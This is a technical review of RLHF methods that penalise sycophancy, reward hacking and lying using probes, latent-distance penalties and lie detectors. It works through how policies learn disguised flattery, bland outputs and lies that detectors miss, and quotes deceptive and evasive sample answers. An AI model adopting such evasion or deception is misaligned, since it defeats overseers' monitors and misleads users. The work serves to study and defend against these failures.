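### The surrogate reward and the choice of λ

The score $S$ in the surrogate reward $\hat R = R - \lambda S$ is the probe's output with the sigmoid removed, so it is unbounded. It is positive for responses the probe classifies as sycophantic and negative for the rest.

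$R$ and $S$ have unrelated units, so λ has to convert between them. To set it, Papadatos and Freedman sampled 32 responses to each poem in a calibration set, using an open language model called OpenChat-3.5. They computed the standard deviations of $R$ and $S$ over the 32 responses, averaged each over the poems, and chose

$$\lambda = 0.75\,\frac{\bar\sigma_R}{\bar\sigma_S}.$$

If rewards typically vary by 2 points and sycophancy scores by 3, λ is 0.5, which makes the penalty vary 0.75 times as much as the reward. The aim was for the original reward to count for more than the penalty. If $R$ and $S$ were uncorrelated, the penalty would account for $0.75^2/(1+0.75^2)$, or 36%, of the surrogate's variance.

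The calibration prompts did not mention the user's opinion of the poem, so the variation in $S$ among those responses can't come from agreeing with anyone and probably reflects differences in tone. Calibrating on prompts that state an opinion might have produced a different λ.

### The test on poems

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for feedback on each poem three times: with no opinion stated, with "I really like the poem", and with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether each stated opinion made the feedback more positive than the neutral request did. The positivity gap is how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. An unsycophantic model would have a gap near zero. Starling-LM, an open chat model, gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap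 of 63 points.

In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4's verdict changed in 17.5% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two pieces of feedback, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

The main experiment used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, to choose among OpenChat-3.5's responses to 300 poems. As the number of candidate responses, N, rose towards 32, the positivity gap grew under the original reward and shrank under the surrogate. GPT-4 judged positivity without using the probe, so the smaller gap reflects more than a lower probe score. But the gap only compares tone, so a model could close it by giving bland feedback on every poem. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the feedback was still good.

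Their appendix repeats the experiment on 100 poems with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on synthetic preferences. This time the original reward already reduced sycophancy as N increased, and the surrogate reduced it further. They suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human annotators' bias, or may be too small to have learned to favour flattery. The first explanation is doubtful as a general rule, because in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it.

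Starling-LM, which is OpenChat-3.5 after further training against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The same reward model thus lowered sycophancy under best-of-N but, if anything, raised it under fine-tuning, so best-of-N results may not predict what training will do.

### How flattery can survive the penalty

Suppose a user loves their own mediocre poem and asks for feedback. An honest answer points out its weaknesses, and a flattering answer gushes. A third answer flatters just as much but is worded like a measured review, with one trivial criticism, and the probe gives it a low score. The invented scores are:

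- Honest: $R=2.0$, $S=-2$
- Flattering: $R=3.0$, $S=3$
- Disguised flattery: $R=2.6$, $S=-1$

| λ | Honest | Flattering | Disguised | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.60 | Flattering |
| 0.14 | 2.28 | 2.58 | 2.74 | Disguised |
| 0.4 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 3.00 | Disguised |
| 0.8 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 3.40 | Honest |

The openly flattering answer scores highest when λ is below 0.1, the disguised flattery when λ is between 0.1 and 0.6, and the honest answer when λ is above 0.6. For these three answers, the 0.75 rule gives a λ of about 0.14, so the disguised flattery scores highest.

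A larger λ helps here only because the probe still scores the disguised answer above the honest one. If the disguised answer had $S=-3$, it would beat the honest answer at every λ, and raising λ would widen its lead.

A large λ also causes a problem, because $S$ has no lower limit. A cold answer that withholds even deserved praise might have $R=0.5$ and $S=-5$. It would overtake the honest answer once λ exceeds 0.5, but the honest answer needs a λ above 0.6 to beat the disguised one, so the honest answer would not win at any λ. Treating negative scores as zero would remove the cold answer's bonus, but it would also remove the honest answer's, and the disguised answer would then beat the honest one at every λ.

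### Errors that a frozen reward model leaves in place

Freezing the reward model rules out representation evasion, even if someone trained a policy against the surrogate with PPO. Semantic evasion, as in the disguised answer, remains possible.

The penalty can also remove agreement that the user deserves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested something close to this on five reward models. They found the direction $u$ (a unit vector) that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers in the final layer's activations, and removed it before the reward head computed the score. With a linear reward head,

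$$w\cdot\big(h-(u\cdot h)\,u\big)+b = R-(w\cdot u)(u\cdot h),$$

which is again $R-\lambda S$, with $S=u\cdot h$ and with λ equal to the weight that the reward head itself puts on agreement.

This had mixed results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. On questions the model could otherwise judge correctly, the rate at which it favoured a user's wrong suggestion fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. On questions it otherwise got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a user's correct suggestion also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. Both measures got worse on school mathematics problems, as the first rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and the second fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information, so a linear correction cannot cleanly separate the two. They derived their direction from examples of agreement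 regardless of who was right. Papadatos and Freedman's film reviews were meant to fix that problem, and a probe trained with examples like those reviews might do less damage.

### Why preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation against a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A=1$ if a response endorses the belief and $A=0$ if it corrects it, and let $U$ be the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N sampling makes a response $N U^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, so the rate of endorsement changes by

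$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when endorsing responses are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. As N grows, only the highest-ranked responses matter, so a reward model can score corrections higher on average and still amplify sycophancy if a few endorsing responses have the highest scores.

The bias comes from the annotators' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsing one. Because the average is taken over log-odds, a few comparisons in which annotators overwhelmingly prefer the correcting response can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer the endorsing one.

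To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses endorsing the user's false belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This fits the opposite results for UltraRM and Starling-RM, although those results involved a user's fondness for a poem rather than a false belief.

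They also derive the smallest penalty that stops the amplification. Let $\eta$ be the strength of optimisation, meaning one divided by the weight on the KL penalty. Ideal training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting policy's endorsing and correcting responses. If the starting policy endorses the false belief with probability $p$, the trained policy does so with probability

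$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Subtracting λ from the reward of every endorsing response multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\eta\lambda}$. The probability returns to $p$ when the two averages are equal, which gives

$$\lambda^\star=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting policy does.

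If rewards are normally distributed within each group, with means $\mu_1,\mu_0$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_0^2$, and the penalty is positive, the formula becomes $(\mu_1-\mu_0)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2)$. The first term is the average advantage of endorsement. If endorsing responses have more variable rewards, the second term grows with the strength of optimisation, so a λ that works under weak optimisation may be too small under strong optimisation.

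The 0.75 rule depends on how much $R$ and $S$ vary, not on how much the reward model favours flattery, so Starling-RM received a penalty although its original reward already reduced sycophancy. The theoretical penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so agreeing with a correct user can still earn full reward, whereas Papadatos and Freedman penalised every response with a positive score. Given these differences, Shapira and colleagues seem generous in describing the earlier experiment as an empirical validation of the simpler form of their penalty, which uses one λ for all prompts.

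They did not test the penalty, and the proof assumes that the value of $A$ is always correct. They warn that any practical detector is noisy and that optimising against one risks exploiting its systematic errors. In the formula, flattering responses that the detector misses keep their full weight of $e^{\eta r}$, while those it catches lose theirs.

### From best-of-32 to a trained policy

Best-of-32 has little opportunity to find such flattery. The factor $N U^{N-1}$ is at most N, so no response becomes more than 32 times as likely. Suppose the policy writes one kind of disguised flattery once in 10,000 responses, and the surrogate scores it one point above everything else. Best-of-32 would select it about 0.3% of the time. Ideal training with a KL weight of 0.1 would multiply its odds by $e^{10}$, so the policy would write it 69% of the time. Training would also have a fair chance of discovering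 it. A run of 400 steps with 256 responses each, the size Wong and colleagues used for their sycophancy-prone medical chat environment, would produce about ten examples even at the original rate.

Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy, citing the complexity of reinforcement learning. No published run appears to have trained a policy against a sycophancy probe on a reward model's activations. The closest experiments either use a different signal or target a different behaviour.

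*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO with a reward aimed at sycophancy but without a probe. In the first version, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed as responses shrank towards the minimum length, which the paper describes as consistent with reward hacking. A floor on response length stabilised training.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward of the same form, $R-\lambda\times\text{length}/100$. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice benchmark alone would not have revealed the drop.

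A sycophancy penalty could have similar side effects, perhaps on length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A policy trained with such a penalty might therefore write longer answers without becoming more honest. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of Papadatos and Freedman's method as undetermined, because the poem experiment did not measure overall quality or any trait other than the one it targeted.

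Penalties of this form sometimes work under reinforcement learning. *hacktrace* (2026) used a probe penalty with λ = 10 to hold a coding model's cheating rate to 1.5% under GRPO. That probe used the policy's own activations and targeted cheating on code, where hidden tests can check whether a solution is genuine, but there is no comparable test for feedback on a poem.

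## Penalties for unusual activations in the reward model

An outlier penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how far a response's activations in the reward model lie from those of ordinary responses. It doesn't need a list of faults, whereas a sycophancy probe targets one fault and needs labelled examples of it. The assumption is that a policy exploiting a reward model ends up writing text unlike what it wrote before.

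*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented a reward model whose internal representation makes such responses stand out. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) then used the distance as a penalty during training.

### The information bottleneck

Reward models learn features that accompany human preference without being part of it. Annotators like detailed answers, detailed answers tend to be long, and so a reward model may come to reward length. InfoRM tries to squeeze such features out. Let $X$ be the prompt and response, $Y$ the annotator's choice, and $Z$ a compressed representation from which the model computes the reward. The objective is

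$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours information that predicts the preference, and the second penalises any further information about the text.

These quantities are intractable for text, so training maximises a lower bound. The encoder is a language model that outputs a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ for each coordinate of $Z$, typically 128 of them. The representation $z$ is a random draw from that Gaussian, and a small network $g$ turns it into a reward. For a chosen response $x_c$ and a rejected one $x_r$, the training objective is

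$$\log\sigma\big(g(z_c)-g(z_r)\big) - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x_c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x_r)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The KL terms apply to the reward model's representation and are separate from the KL penalty on the policy. A coordinate with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ has a penalty of $\tfrac12(m_i^2+s_i^2-1-\ln s_i^2)$. If its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every text, the penalty is zero and the coordinate carries no information. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a penalty of 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss after multiplying by the recommended β of 0.1. The coordinate is then worth keeping only if it reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by at least 0.23.

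With Llama2-7B, compression barely changed accuracy on the kind of preference data used in training, but raised it from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the TruthfulQA gain was only 0.6 points.

The 2024 paper also simulated reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked responses in place of human annotators, and smaller reward models learned from those rankings. One version of the experiment deliberately flipped a quarter of the rankings. When a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained against an ordinary small reward model, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose. Adding a KL penalty to training with the ordinary reward model helped at weights up to 0.001, but larger weights made the final policy worse. The distance penalty did not exist yet, so this result is evidence only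 for the bottleneck.

One test of InfoRM used real preference data and a 7-billion-parameter chat model. GPT-4 compared helpfulness answers from the model trained with InfoRM against those from the model trained with an ordinary reward model and a tuned KL penalty. It judged the InfoRM answers better in 49.0% of comparisons and the other answers better in 19.5%.

### Measuring the distance

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag hacked responses from trained policies and plotted where they fell in the compressed space. Most lay well away from the responses of the starting policy, meaning the policy before reinforcement learning. The 2025 extension found the same pattern with four language models on 15 datasets, and measured it with the Mahalanobis distance,

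$$D=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ over the starting policy's responses.

The covariance rescales each direction by how much ordinary responses vary along it. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.25, a shift of 2 from the mean along the first axis gives $D=\sqrt{4/4}=1$, while the same shift along the second gives $D=\sqrt{4/0.25}=4$. The penalty for a given amount of drift is therefore smaller in directions where the starting policy already varies a lot.

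During training, the policy receives

$$\hat r = r-\gamma D.$$

The best results came with γ = 0.1. In the two-coordinate example, the penalty then lowers the reward by 0.1 for the first shift and 0.4 for the second. An exploit that raises $r$ by 0.3 therefore still increases the total reward if it shifts along the first axis, but not along the second. The reward model stays frozen, so the policy can reduce $D$ only by changing its text.

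The rescaling made a large difference on Llama2-7B. Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from normal ones, whereas the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate them either. The hacked responses must have moved largely along directions in which the starting policy's responses hardly vary. A hack that moved along a high-variance direction would be much harder to catch.

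The penalty for drift can be much smaller with 128 coordinates than in the example with two. The average of $D^2$ over the starting policy's responses always equals the number of coordinates, so an ordinary response has a $D$ of about $\sqrt{128}=11.3$. Shifting it by four standard deviations along one axis raises $D$ to about $\sqrt{128+16}=12$. With γ = 0.1, this shift adds 0.07 points to the penalty instead of 0.4. A hack has to move very far, or along many axes at once, before the penalty outweighs a sizeable gain in reward.

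By the same arithmetic, the penalty could enable a form of reward hacking that the scalar reward alone would not. An ordinary response loses about 1.1 points to the penalty, while a response whose representation is exactly average loses none. A policy can therefore gain reward by writing text whose representation is closer to the average than that of an ordinary response. Such text might be bland, though nobody appears to have tested this.

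*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) guards against a similar problem when penalising responses whose activations point strongly in a direction associated with hacking. The penalty is $\alpha\max(z_i,0)$, where $z_i$ here is the standardised score for how strongly they do so, so only responses with above-average scores are penalised. According to the paper, the policy would otherwise have an incentive to suppress the score. A distance penalty could likewise start only beyond the ordinary range, for example $\gamma\max(D-13,0)$ in 128 dimensions.

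### Results against a KL penalty

In their 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and then ran PPO on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders.

The clearest test uses InfoRM as the reward model throughout and changes only the penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the distance penalty won and lost against the KL penalty. The rest were ties.

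| Model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

The distance penalty led by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness but only 4 to 6 on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to the KL penalty, which constrains individual token probabilities and so limits how far the policy can explore. The distance penalty permits any wording that keeps the representation close to normal.

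The pattern reverses when InfoRM without a penalty is the baseline. InfoRM with the distance penalty won 35–44% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 16–20%, while on helpfulness it won 26–32% and lost 19–28%. This makes sense if InfoRM alone had already prevented most hacking on helpfulness prompts, as the researchers report. When they used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which lowers the risk of hacking, the penalty's lead on helpfulness shrank to 26.3% wins against 24.0% losses.

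The other baselines were ordinary reward models, an average of several reward models' weights (WARM), and ensembles. An ensemble can use the mean of its members' scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions that are more conservative. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. InfoRM with the distance penalty beat all of these on all four models.

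The bottleneck alone performed less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On harmlessness, InfoRM without a penalty lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, by 29.7% to 37.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25.1% to 27.3% on Llama3-8B. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM beat the same baseline by 33.9% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1% to 18.8% on Llama3-8B.

These results don't include an ordinary reward model with the distance penalty, so they don't show whether the bottleneck is needed. Miao and colleagues apply the penalty only to InfoRM because they found that outliers in an ordinary reward model do not reliably mark hacking. In the ordinary model, responses were more scattered, and some that were far from the starting policy's responses were not hacked. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot for each reward model, with no detection rates, and such plots can badly distort distances.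 I think the finding is a good reason not to assume the penalty will work on any given reward model, but only weak evidence that it needs a bottleneck to work.

A method that doesn't use the reward model's internals can also outperform a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this by penalising large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions where they find the reward model more accurate.

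### What GPT-4 counted as a hack

The claim that hacked responses are outliers depends on GPT-4's labels. The prompt listed three faults for GPT-4 to flag: severe repetition, refusing ordinary questions out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. One flagged answer, about unusual Christmas traditions, ends with a long run of good wishes. Another answers a question about soil for cacti and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

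These are real failures, but they are easy to spot. A confident falsehood or skilful flattery meets none of the three criteria, so GPT-4 would label it normal. The experiments therefore show that three conspicuous faults produce unusual representations, but not whether subtler exploits do. GPT-4 also received only the question and the answer, not the reward, so a rambling answer counted as a hack whether or not the reward model had overrated it.

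Miao and colleagues cite their earlier work to show that GPT-4's labels agree closely with human judgment. That makes careless labelling less of a worry, but people applying the same three criteria would miss the same exploits as GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so any blind spots it has would affect both the labels and the win rates.

The researchers also built a detector from the distance. If the starting policy's representations are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and in 128 dimensions only 1% of ordinary responses have a $D$ above about 13. The detector measures the share of responses beyond this cutoff. A response shifted by four standard deviations along one axis would have a $D$ of about 12 and usually go undetected. The researchers also discarded extreme reference responses and applied a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, so the actual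 false positive rate may differ from 1%.

Policies trained with the distance penalty had very low outlier rates, but this is weak evidence that they hacked less, because training had directly reduced the quantity that the detector measures. The detector is a held-out monitor for policies trained without the penalty, since training does not reward them for fooling it. On Llama2-7B, training with an ordinary reward model and stopping when the outlier rate indicated hacking gave better results than using a KL penalty.

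### Uncertainty in the reward head

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, arrived at a similar distance by estimating how wrong the reward head might be. In the linear score $w\cdot h$ of an ordinary reward model, the preference data pins down $w$ well in directions that the training responses cover, and poorly elsewhere. The uncertainty of a score is

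$$U=b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1}h},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i h_i h_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the responses in the preference data and $b$ sets the width of the confidence region. This resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from zero and takes the preference data as its reference instead of the starting policy's responses. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter one. The estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the two models' scores grew, and it tracked the gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on summaries. Distances in an ordinary reward model's last layer can evidently be useful, which counts against the idea that only a bottleneck makes them informative.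 The result doesn't directly contradict the finding of Miao and colleagues, because the two studies used different reference data and defined failure differently.

The two approaches also meet in theory. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism, meaning that the policy optimises the lowest reward consistent with the preference data. For a linear reward, the lowest value over a confidence region around the estimated $w$ is

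$$w\cdot h-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h},$$

where $B$ sets the size of the region. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the representation and that the preference data comes from the starting policy. Neither holds in the experiments, where $g$ is a nonlinear network and the preference data is Anthropic's existing dataset.

The proof also treats choosing the worst $w$ separately for each response as equivalent to choosing one worst $w$ for the whole policy. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing separately is more pessimistic. Two equally likely responses shifted by +2 and −2 along the low-variance axis of the earlier example each have $D=4$, so their average penalty is $4\gamma$. But if an error in $w$ along that axis overrates one response, it underrates the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is unaffected.

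AdvPO uses a single worst-case $w$ for the whole policy and measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses. With GPT-4 and human judgments combined, it beat the version that penalises each response separately by 67.0% to 30.0% on summaries and by 36.0% to 24.5% on dialogue. It also beat a version without reference responses by 74.0% to 17.0% on summaries, where the references were good, and by 36.5% to 30.5% on dialogue, where their quality varied.

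### Hacks that look normal and good answers that don't

Semantic evasion is still possible with ordinary-looking text. If the starting policy often flatters users, flattery contributes to $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so a flattering answer has a typical $D$. The penalty then does nothing to stop training from making flattery more frequent if the reward model favours it. The experiments did not test for this, but one could do so by planting a known fault in the starting policy, training a reward model that overrates it, and checking whether the penalty slows the fault's spread.

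That test would also measure how much the method depends on its reference data. Miao and colleagues checked for outliers on many datasets, but did not report training with deliberately flawed reference responses. A reference set that covers too few kinds of prompt would cause the opposite error, making good answers to other prompts look abnormal.

Good answers can also be unusual because they are better than anything the starting policy writes. Most of the evidence on this comes from penalties on reward uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) penalised disagreement among several reward models. The penalty eliminated overoptimisation in the paper's summarisation test, but the paper notes that it may discourage unfamiliar outputs whether good or bad. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), a penalty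 weight of 0 gave about the same results as a standard reward model, a weight of 10 worked well, and a weight of 50 stopped the policy from exploring enough to learn a stable strategy.

Miao and colleagues varied γ in the latent-distance penalty and found that some hacking still occurred at values below 0.1. They recommend 0.1 over larger values so that the policy can still explore. They also report that responses GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the starting policy's, so the penalty probably does little harm in everyday chat. They did not separately measure its effect on answers that were both unusual and better. A harder task whose best solutions look nothing like the starting policy's attempts would be a more demanding test.

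Members of the same group have also taken the signal from the policy instead of the reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the total size of the activations falls across the policy's final layer, and penalises any change from the starting policy's value. On Llama3-8B, this method beat InfoRM without the distance penalty by 40% to 21% on helpfulness and by 48% to 20% on harmlessness. But because the signal comes from the network being trained, representation evasion becomes possible.

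## Lie-detector and toxicity-probe verdicts used as preference labels

The sycophancy probe and the outlier penalty adjust a response's score. A detector can also act earlier, by influencing which response in a training pair is labeled better. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a language model trained on such labels becomes honest or learns to tell lies that the detector misses. They found both outcomes, depending on how many lies the detector caught, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty.

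### From verdicts to labels

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) is meant to reduce spending on expert reviewers, who can recognise lies. Cheaper reviewers often miss lies and may even prefer them, because a lie can promise more than the truth. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) gives the example of responses that claim to have solved problems the model can't solve. Under SOLiD, experts label a small sample of responses, and a detector is trained on those labels. The experts then review only the responses the detector flags, and cheaper reviewers handle the rest.

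Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of reviewer with a fixed rule. Their dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each contains a list of facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that the facts contradict. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The facts include a glitch that recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The truthful answer reports the glitch, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened. Detector training and the final evaluation each used 5% of the examples, leaving 58,500 for preference learning.

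The detector is a logistic regression on the original model's activations, taken from the middle layer at the end of the response. Its AUROC was 0.993 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the main experiments. Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate, the share of lies flagged, from about 35% to nearly 100% by moving the cutoff.

An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into random labels. An undetected lie beats the truth with probability $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%. For a detected lie, the paper gives 5%, but its own formula gives

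$$\sigma(-1-1)=\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12.$$

The paper probably compared the wrong pair, because a 5% chance corresponds to the three-point gap between a detected lie and an undetected one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with larger models, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. They then either ran DPO on the pairs or trained a reward model on them and ran GRPO against it. They did not use the detector during this training, so the policy could learn about it only through the labels.

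### When lying pays

Suppose the policy can't choose which of its lies escape, and the detector catches each with probability $p$. A lie then earns on average

$$2(1-p)-p=2-3p.$$

This equals the reward of 1 for telling the truth at $p=1/3$, so lying gets less reward than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Random labels raise this threshold slightly. A reward model that could not distinguish detected lies from undetected ones would learn only how often lies are preferred, which is $0.73(1-p)+0.12p$. That falls to one half when the detector catches about 38% of lies.

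The same formula explains why a developer might want a detector. If experts check responses at random, they too must check a third of them before lying stops paying. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 responses of which a tenth are lies. With a cheap detector that flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful answers, SOLiD needs 18,000 expert labels, and a lie earns −0.4. The same number of random checks would cover 15% of responses and leave a lie worth 1.55. (The paper gives 1.475, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

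In practice, catching a third of lies was far from enough. The table compares the average reward for lies in the dataset with how often three trained policies lied on 100 test prompts.

| Detection rate in labelling | Average reward of a dataset lie | Algorithm | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.29 | GRPO | 93% |
| 82% | −0.46 | DPO | 15% |
| 95% | −0.85 | GRPO | 8% |

The model lied about 22% of the time before GRPO training and almost always after it. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so lies like those would have received a much lower average reward than the truth. But the policy learned to tell lies that the detector missed. If a share $q$ of its lies go undetected, the average reward for lying is $3q-1$, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth when $q$ is above two thirds. Nearly all of the policy's lies went undetected, so their average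 reward under the labelling rule was close to 2.

A reward model trained only on the cheap reviewers' labels would also have rewarded lying, since those reviewers prefer lies 73% of the time. But it would have given the policy no incentive to favour lies that this detector misses. The detector's verdicts added that incentive, so a developer could end up with a dishonest model and a detector that no longer catches its lies.

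### Why a high detection rate still helped

An undetected lie is worth more than the truth at any detection rate, so a policy that could reliably find such lies should always lie. Yet GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detection rate was high. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the reward model having too few examples of successful lies to learn what they had in common. The preference data contains about 25,000 undetected lies at a detection rate of 57% but only about 2,900 at 95%, and each of those still loses to the truth 27% of the time.

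They tested this with a stronger reward model that learned each response's assigned reward directly instead of inferring it from noisy comparisons. It correctly identified about 70% of undetected lies when the detection rate was around 60%, about 35% when the rate was 88%, and almost none when the rate was close to 100%. Policies trained against this reward model became honest only at detection rates above about 75%. For the ordinary reward model, the paper gives this threshold as about 60% in one place and 70–75% in others. A better reward model therefore made the policy less honest, because it more accurately represented the labels' preference for undetected lies.

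Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's success at identifying undetected lies rose only from 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying rose from about 25% to 90%. This may be partly because optimisation amplifies small differences. Once lies score even slightly higher than truthful answers to the same prompt, every update favours them, and GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, so a small lead counts as much as a large one.

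### What the evasive answers looked like

In one test prompt, a museum exhibit makes fabricated claims about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified them. The dataset's dishonest answer is a plain yes, which the detector rates as almost certainly a lie. A GRPO policy trained with a detection rate of roughly 68% answered that the goals were part of "verified corporate strategies" and that no independent verification was required. The detector gave this answer a 0.0006 probability of being a lie.

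The detector does more than match phrases. The same lie still scored above 0.999 in casual English, Russian or verse, and a small edit that made it true lowered the score to almost zero. But a false answer that Cundy and Gleave wrote by hand scored only 0.07 because they packed it with words common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately".

These scores come from the original model's activations, so this is semantic evasion. The policy learned to evade the detector without receiving any of its scores, because the reward model had learned to approximate the detector's verdicts and could score new text.

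Language-model judges also have difficulty classifying such answers. Cundy and Gleave measured lying with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues later compared that judge's instructions with stricter ones that count misleading omissions. The deception rate was 57.5% under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones for a policy of their own, trained with a detection rate of 70%. A reviewer who had not seen the verdicts considered 28 of the 33 disputed responses deceptive. The 2025 experiments may therefore understate deception, especially for policies that had learned to be evasive.

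A lower cutoff could still have caught many of these lies, though it would also have raised more false alarms. The GRPO policy trained at the 57% detection rate wrote lies that mostly scored below the cutoff used in training, but many of them scored well above the truthful answers. The policy had apparently learned to stay under that cutoff rather than to match the scores of honest answers. A lower cutoff would be less useful for the DPO policy in the table. Its responses also scored higher than the dataset's truthful answers, but 85% of them were honest, so many of the extra flags would be false alarms.

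### The KL penalty and the choice of algorithm

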